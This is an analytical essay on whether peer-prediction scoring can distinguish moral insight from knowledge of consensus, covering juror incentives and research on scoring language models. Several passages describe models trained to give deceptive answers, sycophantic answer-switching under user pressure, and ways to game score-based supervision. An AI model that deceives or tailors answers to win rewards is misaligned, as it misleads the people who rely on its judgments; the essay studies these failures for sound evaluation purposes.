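If conventionalism is true, legislators can become competent voters fairly easily. They can learn what their community values from polls and advisers, so they should do better than chance at identifying what those values recommend. Schamberger argues that the jury theorem still doesn't apply to them, because many aren't trying to vote for what the community's values recommend. Some vote for what they take to be the national interest, some follow their consciences, and some vote with their party out of loyalty or to avoid a quarrel. They may sometimes choose what the community's values recommend, but only by coincidence. Schamberger concludes that a conventionalist can't assume voters are both competent and sincere, because either they are no better than chance at choosing what the norms recommend or they aren't motivated to choose it.

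Although peer prediction gives all respondents the same financial motive, a respondent who would otherwise have followed her conscience can earn more by saying what her community thinks, as in the two-cause model.

How far this helps depends on how the question is worded. If the designer asks "Does your community consider this wrong?", a respondent can honestly give the conventional answer. If she asks "Is this wrong?", a respondent who rejects conventionalism has to choose between honesty and money. A small bonus may not persuade someone who thinks abortion is murder to call it permissible. Krupka and Weber avoid this conflict by telling respondents that the task is to match other people's answers.

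Payment also directs respondents towards one another's answers, which may not follow the norm. Suppose that 70% of respondents answer by party loyalty regardless of payment. The other 30% want the money, so on questions where the party's position differs from the community's values, they do best to learn the party's position. Payment gives the 30% a uniform motive but moves their answers further from the norm. Paying them to forecast the results of an anonymous survey would reduce this effect, provided that people answer the survey according to their own values.

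### Jurors who earn money by siding with the majority

Kleros, an online arbitration service on the Ethereum blockchain, settles disputes by paying jurors to agree with one another. A typical case might involve a freelancer who says she has finished a website and a client who refuses to pay. People who want to be jurors buy the service's tokens and put some at risk. The software picks jurors at random, and those who put more at risk are more likely to be picked. The jurors look at the evidence and vote. Those who side with the majority share the fees, along with tokens taken from those who don't. The losing party can appeal to a panel about twice as large, and jurors' earnings then depend on the final ruling.

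Kleros relies on an idea of the economist Thomas Schelling, which Krupka and Weber also use. People who need to give the same answer without communicating look for one that stands out, and a shared culture can make an answer stand out. The founders of Kleros expect the fair ruling to stand out.

That is plausible when the contract is clear, but less so when jurors have different ideas of fairness. Suppose Ana is on a panel of three and thinks the freelancer deserves her money, but believes each of the other two jurors independently has only a 40% chance of agreeing. Voting for the freelancer gives her a 64% chance of being in the majority, while voting for the client gives her an 84% chance, so she does better to vote for the ruling she considers unfair.

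Appeals reduce this effect a little, because an outvoted juror can still earn money if a larger panel agrees with her. But the members of that panel, like Ana, earn more by voting for whichever ruling they expect to win.

A high rate of agreement among jurors would be poor evidence that Kleros's rulings are fair, even by a conventionalist's standard, because jurors have a financial reason to agree. A better test would be to show the same disputes to people who earn a flat fee, ask them anonymously which side should win, and compare their answers with the rulings. These people should come from the community whose idea of fairness is supposed to apply. Kleros's jurors own its tokens, and the largest holders serve most often, so their sense of fairness may differ from that of freelancers and their clients.

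### The reformer and the choice of community

The standard objection to conventionalism is that it makes a moral reformer wrong by definition. Schamberger uses the example of same-sex marriage. If a community's values oppose it, a conventionalist must regard that community's law against it as correct, even if she and her own community approve of same-sex marriage, because her community's values have no bearing on another community's law. It would be odd for her to keep criticizing a law that she considers correct.

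The objection doesn't apply to every reformer. A Saudi man who argued in 2017 that women should be free to work might have looked like a radical, but most men in the surveys privately agreed with him. Bursztyn and colleagues mention a similar finding from the United States in 1968, when most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other white people supported racial segregation. If moral truth depends on private attitudes, such reformers can be right while almost everybody thinks they are in the minority, and the truth serum can reward them for reporting their views.

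Conventionalists can also defend reformers who really are in the minority. Schamberger allows that they can criticize a community from the inside, by arguing that a decision conflicts with the community's own values. Martin Luther King Jr. argued this way in 1963 when he said that America had broken the promise of equality in its Declaration of Independence. On this view, a practice can violate a community's deeper norms even though most members accept it, and a reformer can be right because she sees the conflict before they do.

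Schamberger answers that critics who call a policy unjust don't usually mean it as internal criticism. King also appealed to a moral law higher than any country's values. And some communities have deeper norms that support the practice a reformer opposes. In a society whose norms all supported the belief that some people are slaves by nature, an abolitionist would have had no shared norm to appeal to.

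The reply from deeper norms is especially hard to build into peer prediction, which usually scores each question separately. Suppose that 95% of respondents say everyone should be equally free to marry the person they love, and 80% say two men shouldn't be allowed to marry. Under output agreement, someone who gives both popular answers scores 0.95 + 0.80 = 1.75 on average. A reformer who notices the conflict and reverses the second answer scores 0.95 + 0.20 = 1.15. To reward her, the designer would need peers who had already thought through what their own values imply, so the conventionalist would share the constructivist's problem of finding such peers.

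The designer also has to decide whose norms count before she scores anyone. Krupka and Weber describe a study they ran with Rachel Croson on norms of tipping and punctuality. Foreign-born students gave different ratings when trying to match the ratings of American students than when trying to match those of people from their home country. The students evidently knew both sets of norms and could switch between them. If each set is correct for its own community, the same student can be paid for two conflicting answers that are both correct.

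For a conventionalist, choosing the peers settles which answers are correct, while for a realist it affects only how accurate the score is. A Catholic doctor in a secular city belongs to a church, a profession and a city, which may disagree about assisted dying, and the designer can't work out from her answers which of them should judge her. Combining communities may not help. In the earlier example of religious towns and secular cities, each place has a norm about assisted dying, but a sample drawn equally from both splits evenly and so has no norm. People recruited from an online survey platform may not belong to any single community whose norms could make their answers correct.

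## Telling moral insight from knowledge of the consensus, in people and language models

Suppose Ana gets one of the designer's highest scores. She may have worked out which acts are wrong and why, or she may just know what people usually say, and the designer has to find out which.

The philosopher Alison Hills, in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), distinguishes having a true moral belief from understanding why it is true. In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but now realizes that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she trusts, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. If the friend is right and reliable, Eleanor may even know this, but she doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong.

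Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why eating meat is wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reasons herself, including in similar cases where the reasons differ slightly. If Eleanor's friend added "because animals suffer", Eleanor would know why eating meat is wrong, but that isn't enough for understanding, because she might still have no idea whether the reason applies to oysters or to a deer that died in an accident.

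If Eleanor always repeats her friend's answers, any scheme that scores people only on their answers must give both the same score. With good peers, a high score is evidence that Eleanor's beliefs are true, but it is evidence that she understands them only if she had nobody to copy.

### What a forecaster with no opinion earns

Unlike Eleanor, a consensus forecaster doesn't have to believe the answer she gives. In the earlier truth serum example, 40% of respondents said yes and the pooled forecast was 24%. Anyone who knows both figures can score 0.51 by answering yes, whatever she thinks. If she also forecasts 40%, she loses nothing on her prediction score, so her total is 0.51. The average total across all respondents is zero, and an honest respondent who says no and forecasts 16% gets −0.36.

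The forecaster can repeat this on every question. The actual shares add up to 100% and the pooled forecasts never add up to more, so there is always an answer at least as common as people forecast. She picks that answer, so her information score is never negative. If the conditions of Prelec, Seung and McCoy's theorem about surprisingly popular answers hold, her answers will also be correct, although she has never thought about a moral question.

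The truth serum's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that respondents haven't already seen how opinion divides. Dropping the forecasts doesn't solve the problem. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, if Ana's peers say yes half the time, chance agreement is 50% whatever she does. She then earns most by giving the most common answer to each question, and nobody can expect to outscore a person who always knows what that is. In the two-cause model with r = 0.5, average earnings are

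| Peers | A perfect forecaster | Ana, who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Report their consciences | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Report convention | 0.45 | 0.18 |

The forecaster is almost always right among people who report their consciences, because the majority of a large crowd is, but she is right 75% of the time among people who report convention. She uses the same method and ranks first in both groups.

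A language model trained on surveys, advice columns and public debate might be able to predict how people will answer a few thousand moral questions, which few people could do. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's average ratings. This suggests that a model can have much of the knowledge that the truth serum assumes respondents lack, though it doesn't show whether the model was judging the scenarios or forecasting the ratings.

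### Using copies of one model as peers

A designer can limit knowledge of the consensus by scoring a model against itself. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, researchers at Cornell University sample a group of responses from one model to the same question. Each response contains an answer and a forecast of how the group will answer, and its truth serum score is the reward in training. The model's weights and the prompt determine how the answers will tend to divide, but the model would have to sample many responses to work out the split. The researchers accept that models can partly anticipate their own behaviour, which weakens this assumption but doesn't invalidate it.

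They tested the method on true/false factual questions in which a user pressed a particular view. Training reduced the share of answers that the model switched under pressure from 23% to 4% and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. The method needed no answer key and performed about as well as two methods that need one.

The researchers point out that the shared state in this set-up is the model's own belief, which can be false. If a model were confident that fish can't suffer and that catching them for fun is therefore fine, its copies would share the mistake, and training would make the model stick to that answer when a user objected. The method might help a designer find out what a model thinks about fishing, but a high score from the model's own copies would not be evidence that its view was right.

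### Scoring different models against one another

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) starts from the idea that a better-informed person can predict a less-informed one more easily than the reverse. The slides for the paper illustrate this with a circle of radius 1 that rolls around a circle of radius 3. The small circle rotates four times before it gets back to where it started, but the obvious answer is three, and the people who set this question for an American college entrance test in 1982 got it wrong. Someone who knows that the answer is four can easily guess that others will say three.

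To score a model's answer, Qiu and colleagues show it to a second model, which they call the expert, and ask how likely a third model is to give the answer it actually gave. The score is

ln P(third model's answer, given the scored answer) − ln P(third model's answer)

If seeing the answer raises the probability from 10% to 20%, the score is ln 2 = 0.69. A misleading answer that lowers it from 10% to 5% scores −0.69. The expert can be much weaker than the models it helps to score. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start from the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher score. If their starting beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium, provided the differences aren't too large and the pool of models is large and diverse enough.

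The models in the experiments answered 37,079 questions in 85 subjects. In one experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones and recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to grade the answers directly worked less well.

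The scores were a much better guide to accuracy in some subjects than in others. The correlations between a model's average score in a subject and its accuracy there were

- 0.66 in science, technology, engineering and mathematics;
- 0.33 in all other subjects;
- 0.02 in the humanities;
- −0.56 in general knowledge.

These correlations mix differences between subjects with differences between models, so a correlation of 0.02 doesn't prove that the method can't tell good humanities answers from bad ones. But the researchers could check the answers to all these questions, and moral questions are unlikely to be easier for the method. Qiu and colleagues also found deception harder to detect outside the sciences, and suspect this is because the models' starting beliefs differ more there. If so, contested moral questions should be among the hardest cases.

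They also varied the number of deceptive models in a group of four. With an expert of 7 billion parameters, honest models scored higher when only one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive models scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Even then, a deceptive model would generally have scored higher by switching to honesty.

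So a dishonest majority doesn't always reverse the scores. However, the deceptive models had instructions to give false but convincing answers, and no common set of falsehoods to repeat. Free citizens of a slave society would share false beliefs about slavery and report them sincerely, so even a method that rewarded honesty perfectly would reward them.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a related method that needs only one model. The model labels a set of claims as true or false, and an algorithm searches for the labels that are easiest to predict from one another. It tries to maximize the sum, over all claims, of

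ln P(this claim's label, given the claim and all the other labelled claims)

while avoiding contradictions, such as labelling both "A is more helpful than B" and "B is more helpful than A" as true. The other labels do the job that other people's answers do in peer prediction. For example, a model that labels "honesty is more harmless than lying" as true will find it easier to predict that "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" is also true.

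Wen and colleagues tried the method on judgments about which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless. A model trained on its own labels agreed with the majority of four people 68.0% of the time, and one trained on human labels did so 65.5% of the time. Each human label used in training came from one person. The result suggests that the model's labels predict what a small group will say better than one person's labels do, which is what we would expect from a model that is good at forecasting people's judgments.

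Wen and colleagues made up a preference for whichever of two poems mentions the sun, and the method did no better than chance at finding it, because it can find only concepts that are already salient to the model. A moral truth that few writers have ever accepted might be equally hard to find. However, a model might work out an unpopular moral truth from reasons it already knows, which nobody could do for an arbitrary preference about poems. The experiment doesn't test whether models can reach moral truths this way.

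In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied the same algorithm to moral questions. They used 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". Each of the four models labelled at least 81% of the items correctly. On a second collection, ETHICS, one small model's accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on questions about which of two experiences is more pleasant.

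Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that language models have latent moral reasoning abilities, but they measured accuracy largely as agreement with human judgments collected online. Norm Bank's creators describe it as a record of what participants thought. ETHICS excludes ambiguous items and keeps those on which most annotators agreed. Someone with no moral views who could predict the consensus would do very well on both collections, while an insightful dissenter would lose marks.

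They also used a test whose correct answers don't come from a vote. Other researchers had built it for Delphi, an earlier experiment on machine morality. It combines rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities to make statements such as "women have the right to equal pay". On average, the pretrained models made errors 12% of the time without the method and 4% with it. This is better evidence that the method makes models more consistent, since a model that accepts a right for one group should usually accept it for another. But the declaration is famous, and a model could pass because it has learned which principles people officially endorse.

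Labels can also predict one another for reasons unrelated to what the designer asked. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, used statements from a fact-checking website, with uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the researchers asked for accuracy, most of the methods they tested sorted the statements by political leaning instead. They also mixed solutions to maths problems with liberal and conservative claims about values. They hoped for confident labels on the maths and uncertain ones on the politics, but no method produced this result reliably.

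Moral labels might be easy to predict from one another only because they are all progressive or all conservative. A designer could check for this by including questions on which each side's position conflicts with its usual principles, but she would have to suspect a political pattern already.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Using different models as peers might seem to solve the problem of shared beliefs. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has several language models from different developers judge whether a proposed answer is correct. Each receives Kong's determinant payment, calculated from its judgments and those of the other models. The majority verdict then guides the model that proposes the answers. Chen and colleagues report that this improved factual accuracy by more than 10% over existing methods.

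The payment gives each model a reason to report its judgment honestly, but the majority is more accurate than the individual models only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time. If they err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, yet the payments are nearly eight times as high (an average of 0.0625 per pair instead of 0.0081, if yes and no are equally common).

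The evidence suggests that models' mistakes are strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* cites a 2026 warning by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues that polling models doesn't consistently improve accuracy and can amplify shared misconceptions.

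These studies used questions with known answers, and overlapping training data is only one possible reason for the shared mistakes. It is particularly worrying on moral questions, because models trained on much the same internet text will have absorbed much the same conventions. A tenth model may therefore add little independent evidence about whether those conventions are right.

### Changing the peers

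A designer can learn more about a high scorer by changing the conditions and seeing how the score changes. The five tests below are this report's own proposals, though some use published measures.

One test is to score respondents against peers from another moral community. Suppose that, in the two-cause model, two communities each have their own convention, which is right 75% of the time, and the two conventions err independently. Someone who reports her community's convention scores 0.405 against neighbours who do the same, but 0.10 against members of the other community who report theirs. Ana, who is right 90% of the time, scores 0.18 against either group. The designer should collect the answers before anyone knows who the peers will be, so that respondents can't tailor their answers to them.

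If Ana scores as well among foreigners, her score doesn't depend only on local custom. It could still depend on something that both communities share, such as an evolved preference for one's own family or, if Ana is a language model, the same training text. A lower score wouldn't prove that she lacks insight, because the foreigners could be wrong more often than right. A conventionalist would also expect a perfectly competent respondent to do worse among people with different norms.

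The designer can also vary which peers she tells respondents they have, and see whether their answers change. She might ask whether a doctor in Lisbon may lie to a dying patient, and say that she will compare the answers with those of Texan farmers, Danish students or nurses in Manila. The doctor's location should stay the same, since a conventionalist might think the right answer depends on it. As in the Cornell experiment, she could measure the share of answers that switch. Language models sometimes give different answers to an identical prompt, so she also needs to measure how often their answers switch when the stated peers stay the same. If 5% of a model's answers switch then, and 30% switch when the peers change, the model is probably adapting to its audience.

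A respondent whose answers stay the same when the stated peers change isn't tailoring them to those peers. But she might be giving everyone the conventional answers of educated Americans. A model whose training made it very unlikely to change its answers would also pass this test, whatever those answers were.

### Comparing a high scorer with a forecaster and with later opinion

To see how much of a score knowledge of the consensus could explain, the designer can tell some people, or a second copy of a language model, to ignore their own views and give whichever answer they expect to score best. If these forecasters do as well as Ana, her score is no evidence of insight. If Ana scores higher, she knows something about her peers' answers that the forecasters don't. She and her peers may partly see what is right, or she may just be a better forecaster. A lower score wouldn't count against her,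 because even someone with excellent insight scores lower than a perfect forecaster.

The questions on which a model's own answers differ from its forecasts of the consensus are more useful than the totals. Suppose they differ on 60 of 1,000 yes/no questions. The designer could give those 60 to a panel of people who have studied the issues closely, without telling them which answer is which. If the panel preferred the model's own answer on 40 of the 60, that would be unlikely to be chance, since a panel choosing at random would prefer it that often less than 1% of the time. The result would suggest that the model's views reflect more than its knowledge of the consensus, but the difference might only be the opinions of educated people, which the panel would probably share.

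The comparison is also imperfect because a model's forecasts of other people's answers may be biased towards its own answers, as people's forecasts often are. This bias would leave fewer disagreements to examine.

The designer could also compare answers with what informed people came to think later. In 1958, only 4% of Americans told Gallup they approved of marriages between black and white people. By 2021, 94% did. Using old surveys, the designer could calculate scores from only the answers given at the time, then look at the questions on which high scorers disagreed with the majority. If informed opinion later moved towards high scorers' dissenting answers more often than towards low scorers', the scheme was picking out people who reached those later views early.

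The designer should include every question on which informed opinion moved by more than some fixed amount, even if she regrets the change. Otherwise she will be testing whether high scorers agree with her. She should also avoid treating related changes as independent. The probability of anticipating at least 15 of 20 changes by guessing is about 2%, but only if the changes were independent. Opinions about divorce, contraception and sex before marriage moved together, so they may be closer to one change than to three.

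Today's language models were trained on text that shows how these debates turned out, so they can't be tested on past changes. A developer could train a model only on text from before a certain date, or the designer could record a current model's answers and wait for new changes.

Someone who anticipates later moral opinion isn't necessarily right. Opinion can move in a bad direction, as in Schamberger's example of countries that have converged on restricting asylum, and a respondent could also anticipate changes by following trends. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues ask what we can learn about moral progress from the fact that past and future people are not equally good at predicting each other. We can probably learn very little from this alone, because we can read what Americans thought in 1958 and they couldn't read what we think. We would have that advantage even if morals had declined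 since.

### Asking for reasons as well as verdicts

None of these comparisons would distinguish Eleanor from the friend whose answers she repeats. To tell them apart, the designer has to test the abilities Hills describes.

Suppose Ana says it is wrong for the doctor to lie because the lie stops the patient from deciding how to spend his last months. The designer can then change the case so that the patient has asked not to know, or has only an hour to live. Ana's reason is weaker in both versions, so if she understands it, she should be less sure of her verdict or have another reason for it. Changing the doctor's age should make no difference to her verdict. Eleanor could learn the original reason from her friend, but she would struggle with the new versions unless she could ask her friend again. The designer should write cases that nobody has discussed in print, because a language model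 may have read the standard ones along with philosophers' answers to them.

If she has thousands of respondents, she may want to score their written reasons automatically. Qiu and colleagues already score whole answers of 300 to 1,000 words, which are mostly reasoning. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of scoring a text against a reference text on the same subject, using seven collections of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Scores from a language model acting as a judge agreed best with human ratings, but writers could raise them without adding content. Estimates of how much information the two texts share were harder to manipulate, and the most robust of them compared the texts statement by statement.

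A designer could use their checks before trusting a score that rates moral reasons. The score should fall if she deletes every other sentence of an explanation, or if she reverses its verdict and changes nothing else. It shouldn't rise if she adds empty sentences or restates every claim in its strongest form.

Passing these checks would show that respondents can't easily inflate their scores by writing badly. But the score would still measure how much an explanation has in common with other people's, so peer prediction could reward stock reasons as readily as stock verdicts. If nearly all the reference explanations say that eating meat is fine because people have always done it, a respondent who repeats this will score well, and one who offers an original argument about animal suffering will not.

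The changed cases are a better test of understanding because they don't depend on what others wrote. If Ana's verdicts in a dozen unfamiliar cases fit the reason she gave, she is probably using that reason and not reciting it. But a slave owner who believed that some people are slaves by nature could apply that belief to new cases just as consistently. To give him a lower score, the designer would have to judge the belief itself.
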